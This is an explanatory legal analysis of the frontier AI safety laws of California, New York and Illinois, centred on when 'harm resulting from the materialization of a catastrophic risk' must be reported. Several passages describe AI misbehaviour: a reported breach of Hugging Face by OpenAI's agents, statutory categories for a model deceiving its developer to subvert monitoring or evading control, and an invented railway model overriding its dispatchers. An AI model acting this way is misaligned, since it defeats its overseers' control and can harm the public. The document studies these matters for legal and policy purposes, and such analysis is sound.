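# Materialised Catastrophic Risk as a Harm Threshold in AI Law

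## The laws that speak of catastrophic AI risk

A harm threshold is the kind and amount of actual harm that must occur before a legal duty or consequence applies. California, New York and Illinois have each set one in their laws on frontier AI models, the largest general-purpose AI systems. Companies that develop these models must report certain grave events to the state, including "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that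 amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. Under the quoted phrase, a developer must report only when such a risk has resulted in harm.

### Three states, one template

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53* (2025).

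New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

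The definitions in the three statutes are nearly identical. Companies release their leading models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have in effect set a national standard. Whether it lasts depends partly on the federal government. Hochul first signed New York's bill a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. All three statutes also let the state designate a federal reporting rule at least equivalent to its own, and a developer that meets the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty. In Illinois, the federal rule must also include independent audits.

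SB 53 is the narrower successor of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The findings of SB 53 cite the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which an expert group convened by Newsom published in June 2025. Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, thinks the narrowing was a mistake, because the state held that the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

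### Whom the laws cover

In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can cross the threshold after its first version. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In practice, the companies concerned are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* listed when the RAISE Act was still a bill.

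New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. California's SB 53 has neither limit, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that it may therefore reach developers based elsewhere.

### Rules before the event and after it

Lawyers distinguish regulation before the event (*ex ante*) from regulation after it (*ex post*). *Ex ante* rules govern what people do before any harm occurs. For example, an airline must have its aircraft inspected before it sells a seat. *Ex post* rules apply once something has happened, as when the airline must report a crash or compensate the passengers. *Ex ante* rules can prevent harm, but someone has to judge a danger that has not yet appeared. *Ex post* rules rest on firmer evidence, but they apply too late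 to protect the victims.

The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, contained a strong preventive rule. A developer could not release a model if the developer itself determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or very large losses. The amended act, SB 53 and the Illinois law have no such ban. The nearest thing to a licence is a filing that large frontier developers must make to operate in New York or Illinois. It covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models.

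What remains is mostly duties to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, traces this approach to the California Report. It explains that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence, with companies designing their own safety practices and government bodies checking what the companies claim. Separate duties produce the evidence from forecasts and the evidence from incidents.

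### Duties triggered by risk

A large frontier developer has several duties even if none of its models ever hurts anyone. The main one is to publish a frontier AI framework that explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, its response to critical safety incidents, the risks of models it uses only internally, and the protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

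A developer must also comply with its own framework, and the state can penalise it for falling short. This gives the framework some force but also rewards vague drafting, since loose commitments are easier to keep than precise ones. New York's wording leaves a little less room for vagueness. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while in California and Illinois it need only describe how the developer "approaches" them.

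Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, giving the release date, intended uses, any restrictions on use and similar basics. A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. These laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company requires no transparency report. Large frontier developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can set a different schedule by giving written notice, while in New York and Illinois the state office has to agree to it.

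All frontier developers must also refrain from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but need not wait for harm. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give the employee monthly updates. California's SB 53 already requires this channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an Illinois improvement on California.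 The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

Only Illinois requires an audit. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party each year to check whether they comply with the framework and transparency provisions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate in the United States. The auditor examines compliance and internal controls but need not judge whether any model is safe. The Illinois framework duty also begins only in 2028, a year after the state starts taking incident reports. California has required a framework since January 2026, so the delay probably changes little for companies that already publish one.

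### Duties triggered by an incident

The event that a developer must report is a critical safety incident. All three states use the same four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. *Requires harm.*
2. Harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. *Requires harm.*
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. *Requires harm.*
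4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. *Requires no harm.*

Because the category written for stolen weights requires death or injury, it would not cover the theft of a leading model's complete weights if nobody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider version of the category that also covers damage to property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and creates no duty to report.

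Where an incident does qualify, the states differ on how fast the report must arrive, who receives it and what silence costs:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Report due | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
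| Recipient of the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| First annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

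When the reporting period starts may matter as much as its length. In California the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. In New York the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois uses reasonable belief alone. A developer with good but incomplete evidence that an injury followed from a loss of control over its model would probably have to report within three days in New York or Illinois, but in California it could argue that it had not yet discovered the incident. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and trigger for New York, but legislative leaders negotiated the stricter version, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

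The 24-hour rule covers only a *critical safety incident* that the developer finds is about to kill or seriously injure someone. The event must therefore already fit one of the four categories, three of which require that harm has occurred. If a developer sees a serious danger coming, but no one has been injured and the model has not engaged in deception, the rule does not clearly require it to warn anyone. The 24-hour disclosure goes to an authority suited to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. Wiley Rein's lawyers read the New York act as still requiring the ordinary report within 72 hours.

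The report can be short. It gives the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether the event meets the threshold. Members of the public can also submit reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

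Very little of this reaches the public directly, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. The public will see annual reports of anonymised and aggregated information, and Cal OES must produce California's each year from 1 January 2027. By the same date, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This review does not extend to "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so SB 53 provides for regular review of whom the law covers but not of the harm threshold. The annual reports in New York and Illinois can address the threshold too, since they must include any recommended changes to the act as a whole.

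### Penalties

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in the table. The original RAISE Act would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster, and the amendment cut both by 90%. New York and Illinois add $1,000 for each day that a large frontier developer fails to make the required company filing.

The penalties apply to failures of disclosure and self-discipline: a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident, a breach of the company's own framework or, in Illinois, a missing audit. They do not apply to the harm itself, so a developer whose model contributed to a disaster would owe no civil penalty under any of these acts if it had followed its framework and reported on time, though each act leaves duties under other laws intact. Only large frontier developers face the penalties.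 The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the pattern common to all three states. It requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident, but its penalty clause names only the large ones. If a smaller company trained a model above the computing threshold and failed to report an incident, the attorney general could not seek a civil penalty under that clause.

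## What it means for a catastrophic risk to materialise

A developer must judge for itself whether an event is reportable, so its lawyers will have to interpret "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" before any official does. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "catastrophic risk" but not "materialization". The phrase has two plausible meanings, and a model-assisted attack that killed a dozen people could count under only one of them.

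### The definition, element by element

The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) starts with a "foreseeable and material risk" that comes from a developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. Because storage and use count, a model can pose a catastrophic risk even if the developer never releases it.

A risk is foreseeable if someone could have anticipated it, whether or not anyone did. The definition does not specify who that someone is, or when they should have been able to see the risk coming. A risk is material if it is large enough to matter. Here too the statute gives no number, so a developer cannot tell from the text whether a one-in-10,000 chance qualifies. (Despite the shared root, "material" in this sense has nothing to do with "materialization".)

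The risk must be that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The model need not be the only cause, but the statute does not specify how large its part must be. If a model contributed to thousands of unconnected small frauds, the losses could total more than $1 billion without meeting the definition.

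The incident must also involve at least one of the three listed kinds of model conduct, each a branch, or "limb", of the definition. This report calls them the weapons limb (expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon), the unsupervised-crime limb (a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight) and the evasion limb (escape from the control of the developer or user).

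The weapons limb assumes a human who wants the weapon, so human supervision makes no difference to it. The unsupervised-crime limb, however, does not apply if a person meaningfully oversees the model. Because a model cannot itself be guilty of a crime, whoever applies this limb has to ask whether the conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Murder and theft depend on the offender's intent, but the statute does not explain whether to assume that the imagined human had that intent. The evasion limb requires neither a weapon nor a crime, and it depends on the meaning of "control", which the statute does not define.

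A legislative staff analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), explains why these three were chosen. The *California Report*, written by an expert group, had advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add to what older technologies such as search engines already pose. The committee argued that each limb describes something that used to take expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model can put that information together and guide the person through making a new one. This explains the weapons limb and cyberattacks well, but it is a poor explanation of assault or theft, which have never required expertise. For those the committee relies on a different novelty, the model's ability to act with little or no human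 prompting.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of any size), so a rival company's chatbot does not count as a public source. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This last exclusion seems to add nothing, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

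### The strict reading and the loose reading

The statute uses the single word "materialization" to connect the possible events described above to the reporting duty, which concerns events that have happened.

Suppose a house is at risk of being destroyed by a flood. One spring the river rises and ruins the carpets. It is natural to say either that the risk has materialised, because the flood came, or that it has not, because the house is still standing. The two readings of the state laws differ in the same way.

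On the strict reading, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses, so it materialises only when harm on that scale occurs. On the loose reading, a catastrophic risk is a kind of danger, and it materialises when that danger harms anyone, provided it could have caused harm on that scale. An agent's theft of $500 from one bank account would not qualify unless the same conduct could foreseeably have led to losses above $1 billion.

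### Testing the readings against the text

The statutory category describes the damage only as "harm" and sets no minimum. A supporter of the strict reading would reply that it does not need one, because the definition of "catastrophic risk" already includes figures. If the full definition replaces the term, the category covers harm resulting from the materialisation of a risk of more than 50 casualties, and the obvious way for such a risk to materialise is for more than 50 people to die or suffer serious injury.

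The words "resulting from" slightly favour the loose reading. If the mass casualties are themselves the materialisation, they do not result from it. The phrase makes better sense if the materialisation comes first and the harm follows, as when an agent escapes its developer's control and people are then harmed. But people often use the phrase without meaning a sequence, as in "losses resulting from a bankruptcy".

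The deception category supports the strict reading. It covers a model that deceives its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the drafters had words for an event that reveals a catastrophic danger without producing a catastrophe. If they had wanted developers to report any injury that revealed such a danger, they could have used similar words in the category for materialised risks.

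Courts also try to avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant. The categories for stolen weights and for loss of control already require a report after a single injury. On the strict reading, the category for materialised risks adds mass casualties caused with a model that was not stolen and stayed under control, such as a large chemical attack by a user who got expert help from it. It also adds property losses above $1 billion, since the other two categories cover only death and bodily injury. On the loose reading, it adds smaller harms of the same sorts, as long as a catastrophe was foreseeable. Because the category adds something on either reading, the principle does not settle the matter.

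The strict reading can have strange results. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person breaks an arm as a result, but need not report that a model gave expert help to a terrorist whose nerve agent killed exactly 50 people and seriously injured nobody else.

The strict reading also fits poorly with the 24-hour rule on urgent warnings, which applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If a risk materialises only when harm reaches the full figures, a developer whose model had helped someone make a chemical weapon would owe this warning only after more than 50 people had been killed or badly hurt. On the loose reading, the developer would owe it as soon as there were any victims, while the police could still protect others.

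SB 53 also requires a liberal construction "to effectuate its purposes". According to the legislature's findings, one purpose of incident reports is to keep the authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A threshold of 51 casualties serves that purpose badly, because a risk that has already caused a mass disaster is no longer emerging. A court could therefore rely on the liberal-construction requirement to adopt the loose reading. A company facing a penalty would answer that a liberal construction can resolve doubts about a definition but cannot remove its figures.

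The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has a nearly identical finding but no such clause. It lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, including additional reporting requirements, so New York could settle the question by regulation. The only regulations that SB 53 expressly authorizes Cal OES to adopt are those designating equivalent federal rules, so California's answer will probably have to come from a court or the legislature.

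### What drafters and lawyers have made of it

The committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 is the closest thing to an official explanation, and it supports both sides. It lists a late amendment that narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This wording confirms that near misses were meant to drop out of those categories, but it includes no minimum amount of harm. Elsewhere the committee describes the reporting system as a way to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", which makes sense only if reports arrive before harm reaches the threshold figures.

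The committee also gives an example of a critical incident that a developer would have to report to law enforcement, in which the developer discovers that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. Nobody in this example has been hurt yet. Neither reading of the enacted wording would cover the incident unless the model had also deceived its developer. The example suggests that the committee's staff expected a broad duty, but it is so much broader than the text that a court could hardly use it to interpret the text.

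Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, take the strict reading in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They describe the harm that the three harm-based categories require as ranging from bodily injury up to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and they conclude that none of the three applied to the breach. They do not argue for this interpretation or consider another. They also dislike its consequence, saying that if companies report only disasters, the state learns nothing that it and the public would not already know. This is slightly overstated, because the state might know about the deaths without knowing that a model had contributed to them, although it would still learn of the model's role only after the deaths.

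Law firms have mostly avoided the question. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) goes through the definition's elements and then repeats the statutory phrase without explaining it. Goodwin shortens the phrase to harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, leaving out "materialization". This is probably just abbreviation, but it makes the loose reading easier, since the harm then only has to come from the risk. New York's legislators also omitted the word in another part of their act, which preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that somebody else is responsible for harm "resulting from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident". People who write that harm results from a risk seem to think of the risk more as an existing hazard, like an unstable cliff, than as a forecast. However, this is weak evidence, and it concerns a different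 clause.

The strict reading is more likely to prevail. It gives the defined term its full meaning, it explains why the deception category is worded differently, and the only commentators here who take a position have adopted it. The loose reading fits the purpose of the law better and remains open, especially in California, so a large developer that dismissed a smaller disaster as unreportable would be taking a risk. Failing to file a required report can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, far more than a short report would cost to file. A company might still hesitate because the report must explain why the incident qualifies. On the loose reading, that explanation would amount to an admission that the company's model had posed a foreseeable risk of catastrophe.

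### Where the wording differs

SB 53 defines its terms twice. The definitions in California's Business and Professions Code apply to what developers must publish and report. Those in the Labor Code apply to whistleblower protections and differ in two ways.

The Labor Code uses the term "foundation model" where the Business and Professions Code uses "frontier model". A foundation model is any AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, with no minimum computing power. An employee who works on these risks at a frontier developer can therefore be protected when warning about a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, although the company would have no duty to report harm from that model. "Frontier model" seems to be the newer term, because the committee's list of late amendments includes the exclusion of foundation models below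 the computing threshold. Legislators may have left the Labor Code unchanged on purpose, to protect employees more broadly, or they may have overlooked it.

The other difference is that the Labor Code's category for stolen weights is wider and includes damage to property. This has some bearing on the meaning of "harm" in the category for materialised risks, which is the same in both codes. The drafters specified the kinds of harm they meant in the neighbouring categories but not in this one, so "harm" here presumably covers lost property as well as injured people.

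The two versions are easy to confuse. Goodwin's summary of the reporting duty describes loss of control of a "foundation model", which is the Labor Code's wording. The legislature was inconsistent too. The reporting chapter encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold, but every category of critical safety incident in that chapter requires a frontier model, so, read literally, no such incident can exist. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely too much on any single word in the statute, including "materialization".

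The official text of New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), ends the evasion limb with the words "developer or user", exactly as in California. Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, adds that the model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". That qualifier would make the definition of catastrophic risk circular, because it uses the term being defined. In the official text it appears only in the deception category, and the law firm probably carried it over by mistake. A Senate amendment to the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, ends the limb in the same place, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

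### Catastrophes that nobody foresaw

The definition covers only foreseeable risks. Taken literally, it excludes a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen, however many people it kills, so the developer would not have to report it under this category. This seems backwards, since the state learns most from events that surprise everyone. Arnold and Llerena propose close to the opposite rule, under which a developer would report whatever was most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including anything unexpected.

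An event can be foreseeable even if the company did not foresee it. If failing to predict an event exempted a company from reporting it, the companies with the most careless risk assessments would have to file the fewest reports. A court would more likely ask what a competent developer could have anticipated, and it could look for evidence in the risk assessments that the company and its rivals had published.

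Whether the risk was foreseeable would depend largely on how broadly the court described the event. A damaging cyberattack by an AI agent is plainly foreseeable, and SB 53's own findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns. But probably no one could have foreseen that an agent would combine two particular software flaws to reach a particular company's server on a particular date. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require anyone to have predicted exactly how it came about. If they took the same approach here, few events within the three limbs would be found unforeseeable.

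Whether an event qualifies also depends on when the risk is judged. After a disaster, almost any cause looks foreseeable, so a test applied with hindsight would exclude almost nothing. A test applied as of the day before would exclude some events, and requiring the risk to be "material" would exclude a few more. An accident with odds of one in ten million can still happen, and the fact that it happened does not prove that it was more likely than that.

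This problem arises because the drafters used one definition for two purposes. Foreseeability is a sensible condition on the duty to assess risks, because no company can assess a danger that nobody can imagine. It makes much less sense as a condition on the duty to report a disaster that has already occurred, because the developer does not need foresight to know about it.

### Four invented cases

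In each of the following invented cases, nobody stole the model's weights and the model did not deceive its developer.

| Case | Materialised risk, strict reading | Materialised risk, loose reading | Reportable as loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model-assisted chemical attack kills 12 | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong medical advice kills 200 | No | No | No |
| An agent steals $2 billion under human supervision | No | No | No |
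| An unforeseen failure kills 300 | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts | Yes, if the developer lost control |

In the chemical attack, a frontier model gives a user expert-level help that was not publicly available, and the user releases the resulting chemical in a station. The conduct clearly falls within the weapons limb, and it was foreseeable that such a weapon could kill more than 50 people. Only the size of the harm is in doubt, so the two readings give opposite answers. The loss-of-control category does not apply, because the model did what its user wanted. If 12 people died and another 40 were seriously injured, the total would be 52 and the developer would have to report under either reading.

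The medical case involves far more deaths, but their number is irrelevant because none of the listed conduct occurred. A model tells many patients to take a dangerous dose, and 200 of them die. The model has not helped with a weapon, evaded anyone's control, or carried out a cyberattack. A human who gave the same advice by mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault. A grossly careless human adviser might be guilty of manslaughter, but manslaughter is not on the list. It is also doubtful that the deaths form a single incident, because they resulted from separate conversations.

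In the theft, a criminal directs an agent that takes $2 billion from a bank, and he checks each important step. The loss is double the threshold, but the unsupervised-crime limb does not apply because the agent has meaningful human supervision. The limb does not require the supervisor to be honest. A prosecutor might try the evasion limb by arguing that the thief had talked the model out of its developer's safety restrictions, but this is strained because the limb concerns a model that evades control, and here the user did. The state's best argument would be that the oversight was not "meaningful", which might succeed if the thief had merely clicked "approve" several thousand times without reading anything.

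Suppose a frontier model runs the signals on a railway and, after an update, behaves in a way that no one had thought possible, causing two trains to collide and killing 300 people. If the model simply set a signal wrongly and the dispatchers could have corrected it, its conduct is none of the kinds listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, and these laws do not require the developer to report the deaths. If it kept overriding the dispatchers, it evaded its user's control, which raises the question of whether the risk was foreseeable. The developer would have to report the collision either way, because the loss-of-control category requires only death or bodily injury.

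The loss-of-control category does not apply when nobody is hurt. If the model had instead wrecked the railway's empty rolling stock and destroyed its computer systems at a cost of $3 billion, the duty to report would depend on whether someone could have foreseen the damage.

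## How the harm is counted

The exact $3 billion loss in the last example was invented. People who estimate real losses disagree about what to include, and casualty counts change for weeks. The definition of catastrophic risk measures harm by the number of casualties, the value of the property and whether either total arises from a single incident. All three matter however a court interprets "materialization", because even on the loose reading the harm must have been capable of reaching the casualty or property threshold.

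### How the figures changed

The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early draft of SB 1047 that referred to "mass casualties" from weapons without giving a number. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model committed autonomously, the draft set a minimum of $500 million in damage. The version that the California Legislature passed in August 2024, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), extended "mass casualties" to cyberattacks and autonomous crimes but still did not define the phrase. It also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so counting alone could not have settled every case.

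Numbers for people appeared in 2025, in New York's first RAISE Act and in the July draft of SB 53. The wording around the numbers changed as well:

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Limit to one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed in August 2024 and then vetoed | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million of damage, adjusted yearly for inflation | None; covers "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" |
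| RAISE Act, first version, passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | None |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" | "Single incident" |
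| RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315, 2026 | More than 50 | As in SB 53 | "Single incident" |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, defends the high threshold as capturing "only the most dire situations", but does not explain why the figure should be 100 people. By September the figure was 50, and the committee's September analysis does not explain that one either. It lists amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns but omits the lower casualty figure, presumably because that change made the bill broader. New York dropped its own figure when it rewrote the RAISE Act, an amendment that Morrison Foerster describes as bringing the act closer to California's law.

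The $1 billion figure in SB 53 is twice the one in SB 1047, but inflation will reduce its real value. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts every year in line with California's consumer price index, while the reporting chapter of SB 53 has no such adjustment. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy roughly what $740 million buys now.

### More than 50 people

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Property damage counts separately, so an attack that killed 50 people and destroyed $950 million of property would meet neither threshold.

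Summaries of these laws often mention deaths but not injuries. The Assembly committee's synopsis of SB 53 refers to "more than 50 deaths". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* compares "100+ deaths" in New York's first version with "50+ deaths" in California. Readers relying on either summary would underestimate how easily a chemical attack could qualify, since such attacks can injure far more people than they kill.

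It is much harder to decide who is seriously injured. AGORA's copy of SB 53 uses three terms for injury and defines none of them. Loss of control is reportable if it causes "bodily injury", the 24-hour warning concerns "serious physical injury", and the definition of catastrophic risk uses "serious injury". Courts normally assume that different words in a statute have different meanings, so a "serious injury" must be worse than a bruise. The term may also be broader than "serious physical injury", in which case lasting psychiatric harm could count.

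SB 1047's provision on autonomous crimes used "great bodily injury", a term that California's criminal courts have interpreted for decades. SB 53 dropped the term, so lawyers will look elsewhere for definitions, and those in California and New York differ. California's workplace safety law treats an injury as serious if the worker needs inpatient hospital treatment, beyond observation or tests, or suffers an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement. New York's law on car accidents defines "serious injury" to include any fracture, as well as a lesser injury that keeps the victim from ordinary activities for 90 of the 180 days after the accident. Neither definition governs frontier AI, but a court could borrow either. A victim who broke a wrist and went home the same day would be seriously injured under the New York definition but not under the California one.

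Illness must count as injury in some cases, because the weapons limb covers biological weapons, whose victims fall ill. It is less clear whether people are injured as soon as they are infected or only when they develop symptoms. The answer affects the total and, in an outbreak, the date it passes 50.

### More than $1 billion in property

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define property as "tangible or intangible property", which includes bank balances, patents and data as well as buildings. The enacted phrase, "damage to, or loss of, property", clearly covers theft. The July draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which fitted theft awkwardly because a thief need not damage anything. Money must still be property under the enacted wording, or it would make little sense to list theft and extortion among the conduct covered. The committee's September commentary still used the July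 phrase, so its staff either thought the change made no difference or forgot to update the paragraph.

Both states exclude losses in the value of equity. According to the committee, California added this exclusion in a late amendment, and the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's text gives it a section of its own. Without it, an embarrassing but harmless breach could cross the $1 billion threshold, since a company worth $200 billion loses more than that if its share price falls by 0.6%. The exclusion would not apply if an agent stole $1.1 billion worth of shares from an investor, because the investor would have lost the shares themselves, not just some of their value.

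The largest open question is whether lost income counts, because it often makes up much of the cost of a cyberattack. Suppose an attack grounds an airline for three days without damaging its aircraft. The natural meaning of the words weighs against counting the lost ticket sales, because a sale that has not happened is not yet anyone's property. The drafters also removed the reference to "rights in money", which would have fitted lost payments better. However, they excluded one purely financial loss by name, which they would not have needed to do if "property" covered only stolen or broken things. Some lost income could still count indirectly, because courts often award the owner of a damaged thing the value of its use while it is out of service. Income lost without any damage probably does not count.

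Clean-up costs are more likely to count. The cost of repair is an ordinary measure of property damage, so the cost of decontaminating a poisoned building or restoring servers wiped by malware should count. A court might cap the amount at the property's value, which would matter if it cost $40 million to clean a $10 million building. The cost of police overtime, or of antibiotics for people who might have been exposed, is not property damage. For the same reason, precautionary costs, such as those of a company that shuts down its own healthy network for a week, probably don't count.

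If an agent copies the weights of a rival company's model, the rival still has the weights and loses only its exclusive control of them, which might be worth more than $1 billion. If the agent was itself a frontier model acting without meaningful supervision, its developer might have to report the theft as a materialised risk, even if nobody was hurt.

The total can also depend on the date of valuation. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. Most of it was ether, which lost more than 40% of its price within two months. If an unsupervised frontier model committed such a theft, the loss would exceed the threshold at the price on the day of the theft but might fall below it at a later price. The statutes do not specify a date, though a court would probably choose the day of the theft.

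### A single incident

The harm from a single incident can occur in many places and over a long time, because the definition requires only that the harm "arise from" the incident. If someone releases a virus once and it kills people on three continents over six months, all the deaths arise from one release. It is harder to decide whether harm arises from a single incident when it results from many acts.

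The statutes define a frontier model by its training, so 1,000 copies of the same trained model are still one frontier model. For counting harm, whether the copies' acts form one incident matters more than the number of copies.

Insurers have disputed a similar question for decades, because many policies limit the payment for each "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed that the two aircraft had caused two occurrences, which would have doubled a limit of about $3.5 billion. His insurers replied that the coordinated attack was one occurrence. Two juries gave different answers in 2004, depending on the wording that bound each insurer.

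State courts also differ on what counts as one incident. California courts usually ask whether the losses have one underlying cause. New York courts consider how close the events were in time and place and whether they formed one unbroken chain. Suppose that a criminal instructs 1,000 copies of an agent to rob 1,000 banks of $2 million each, then has no further involvement. If all the thefts happen within an hour, they are one incident under either approach, and the $2 billion total exceeds the threshold. If the thefts are spread over four months, a court looking for one cause could still find one incident, while a court looking at time and place could find hundreds.

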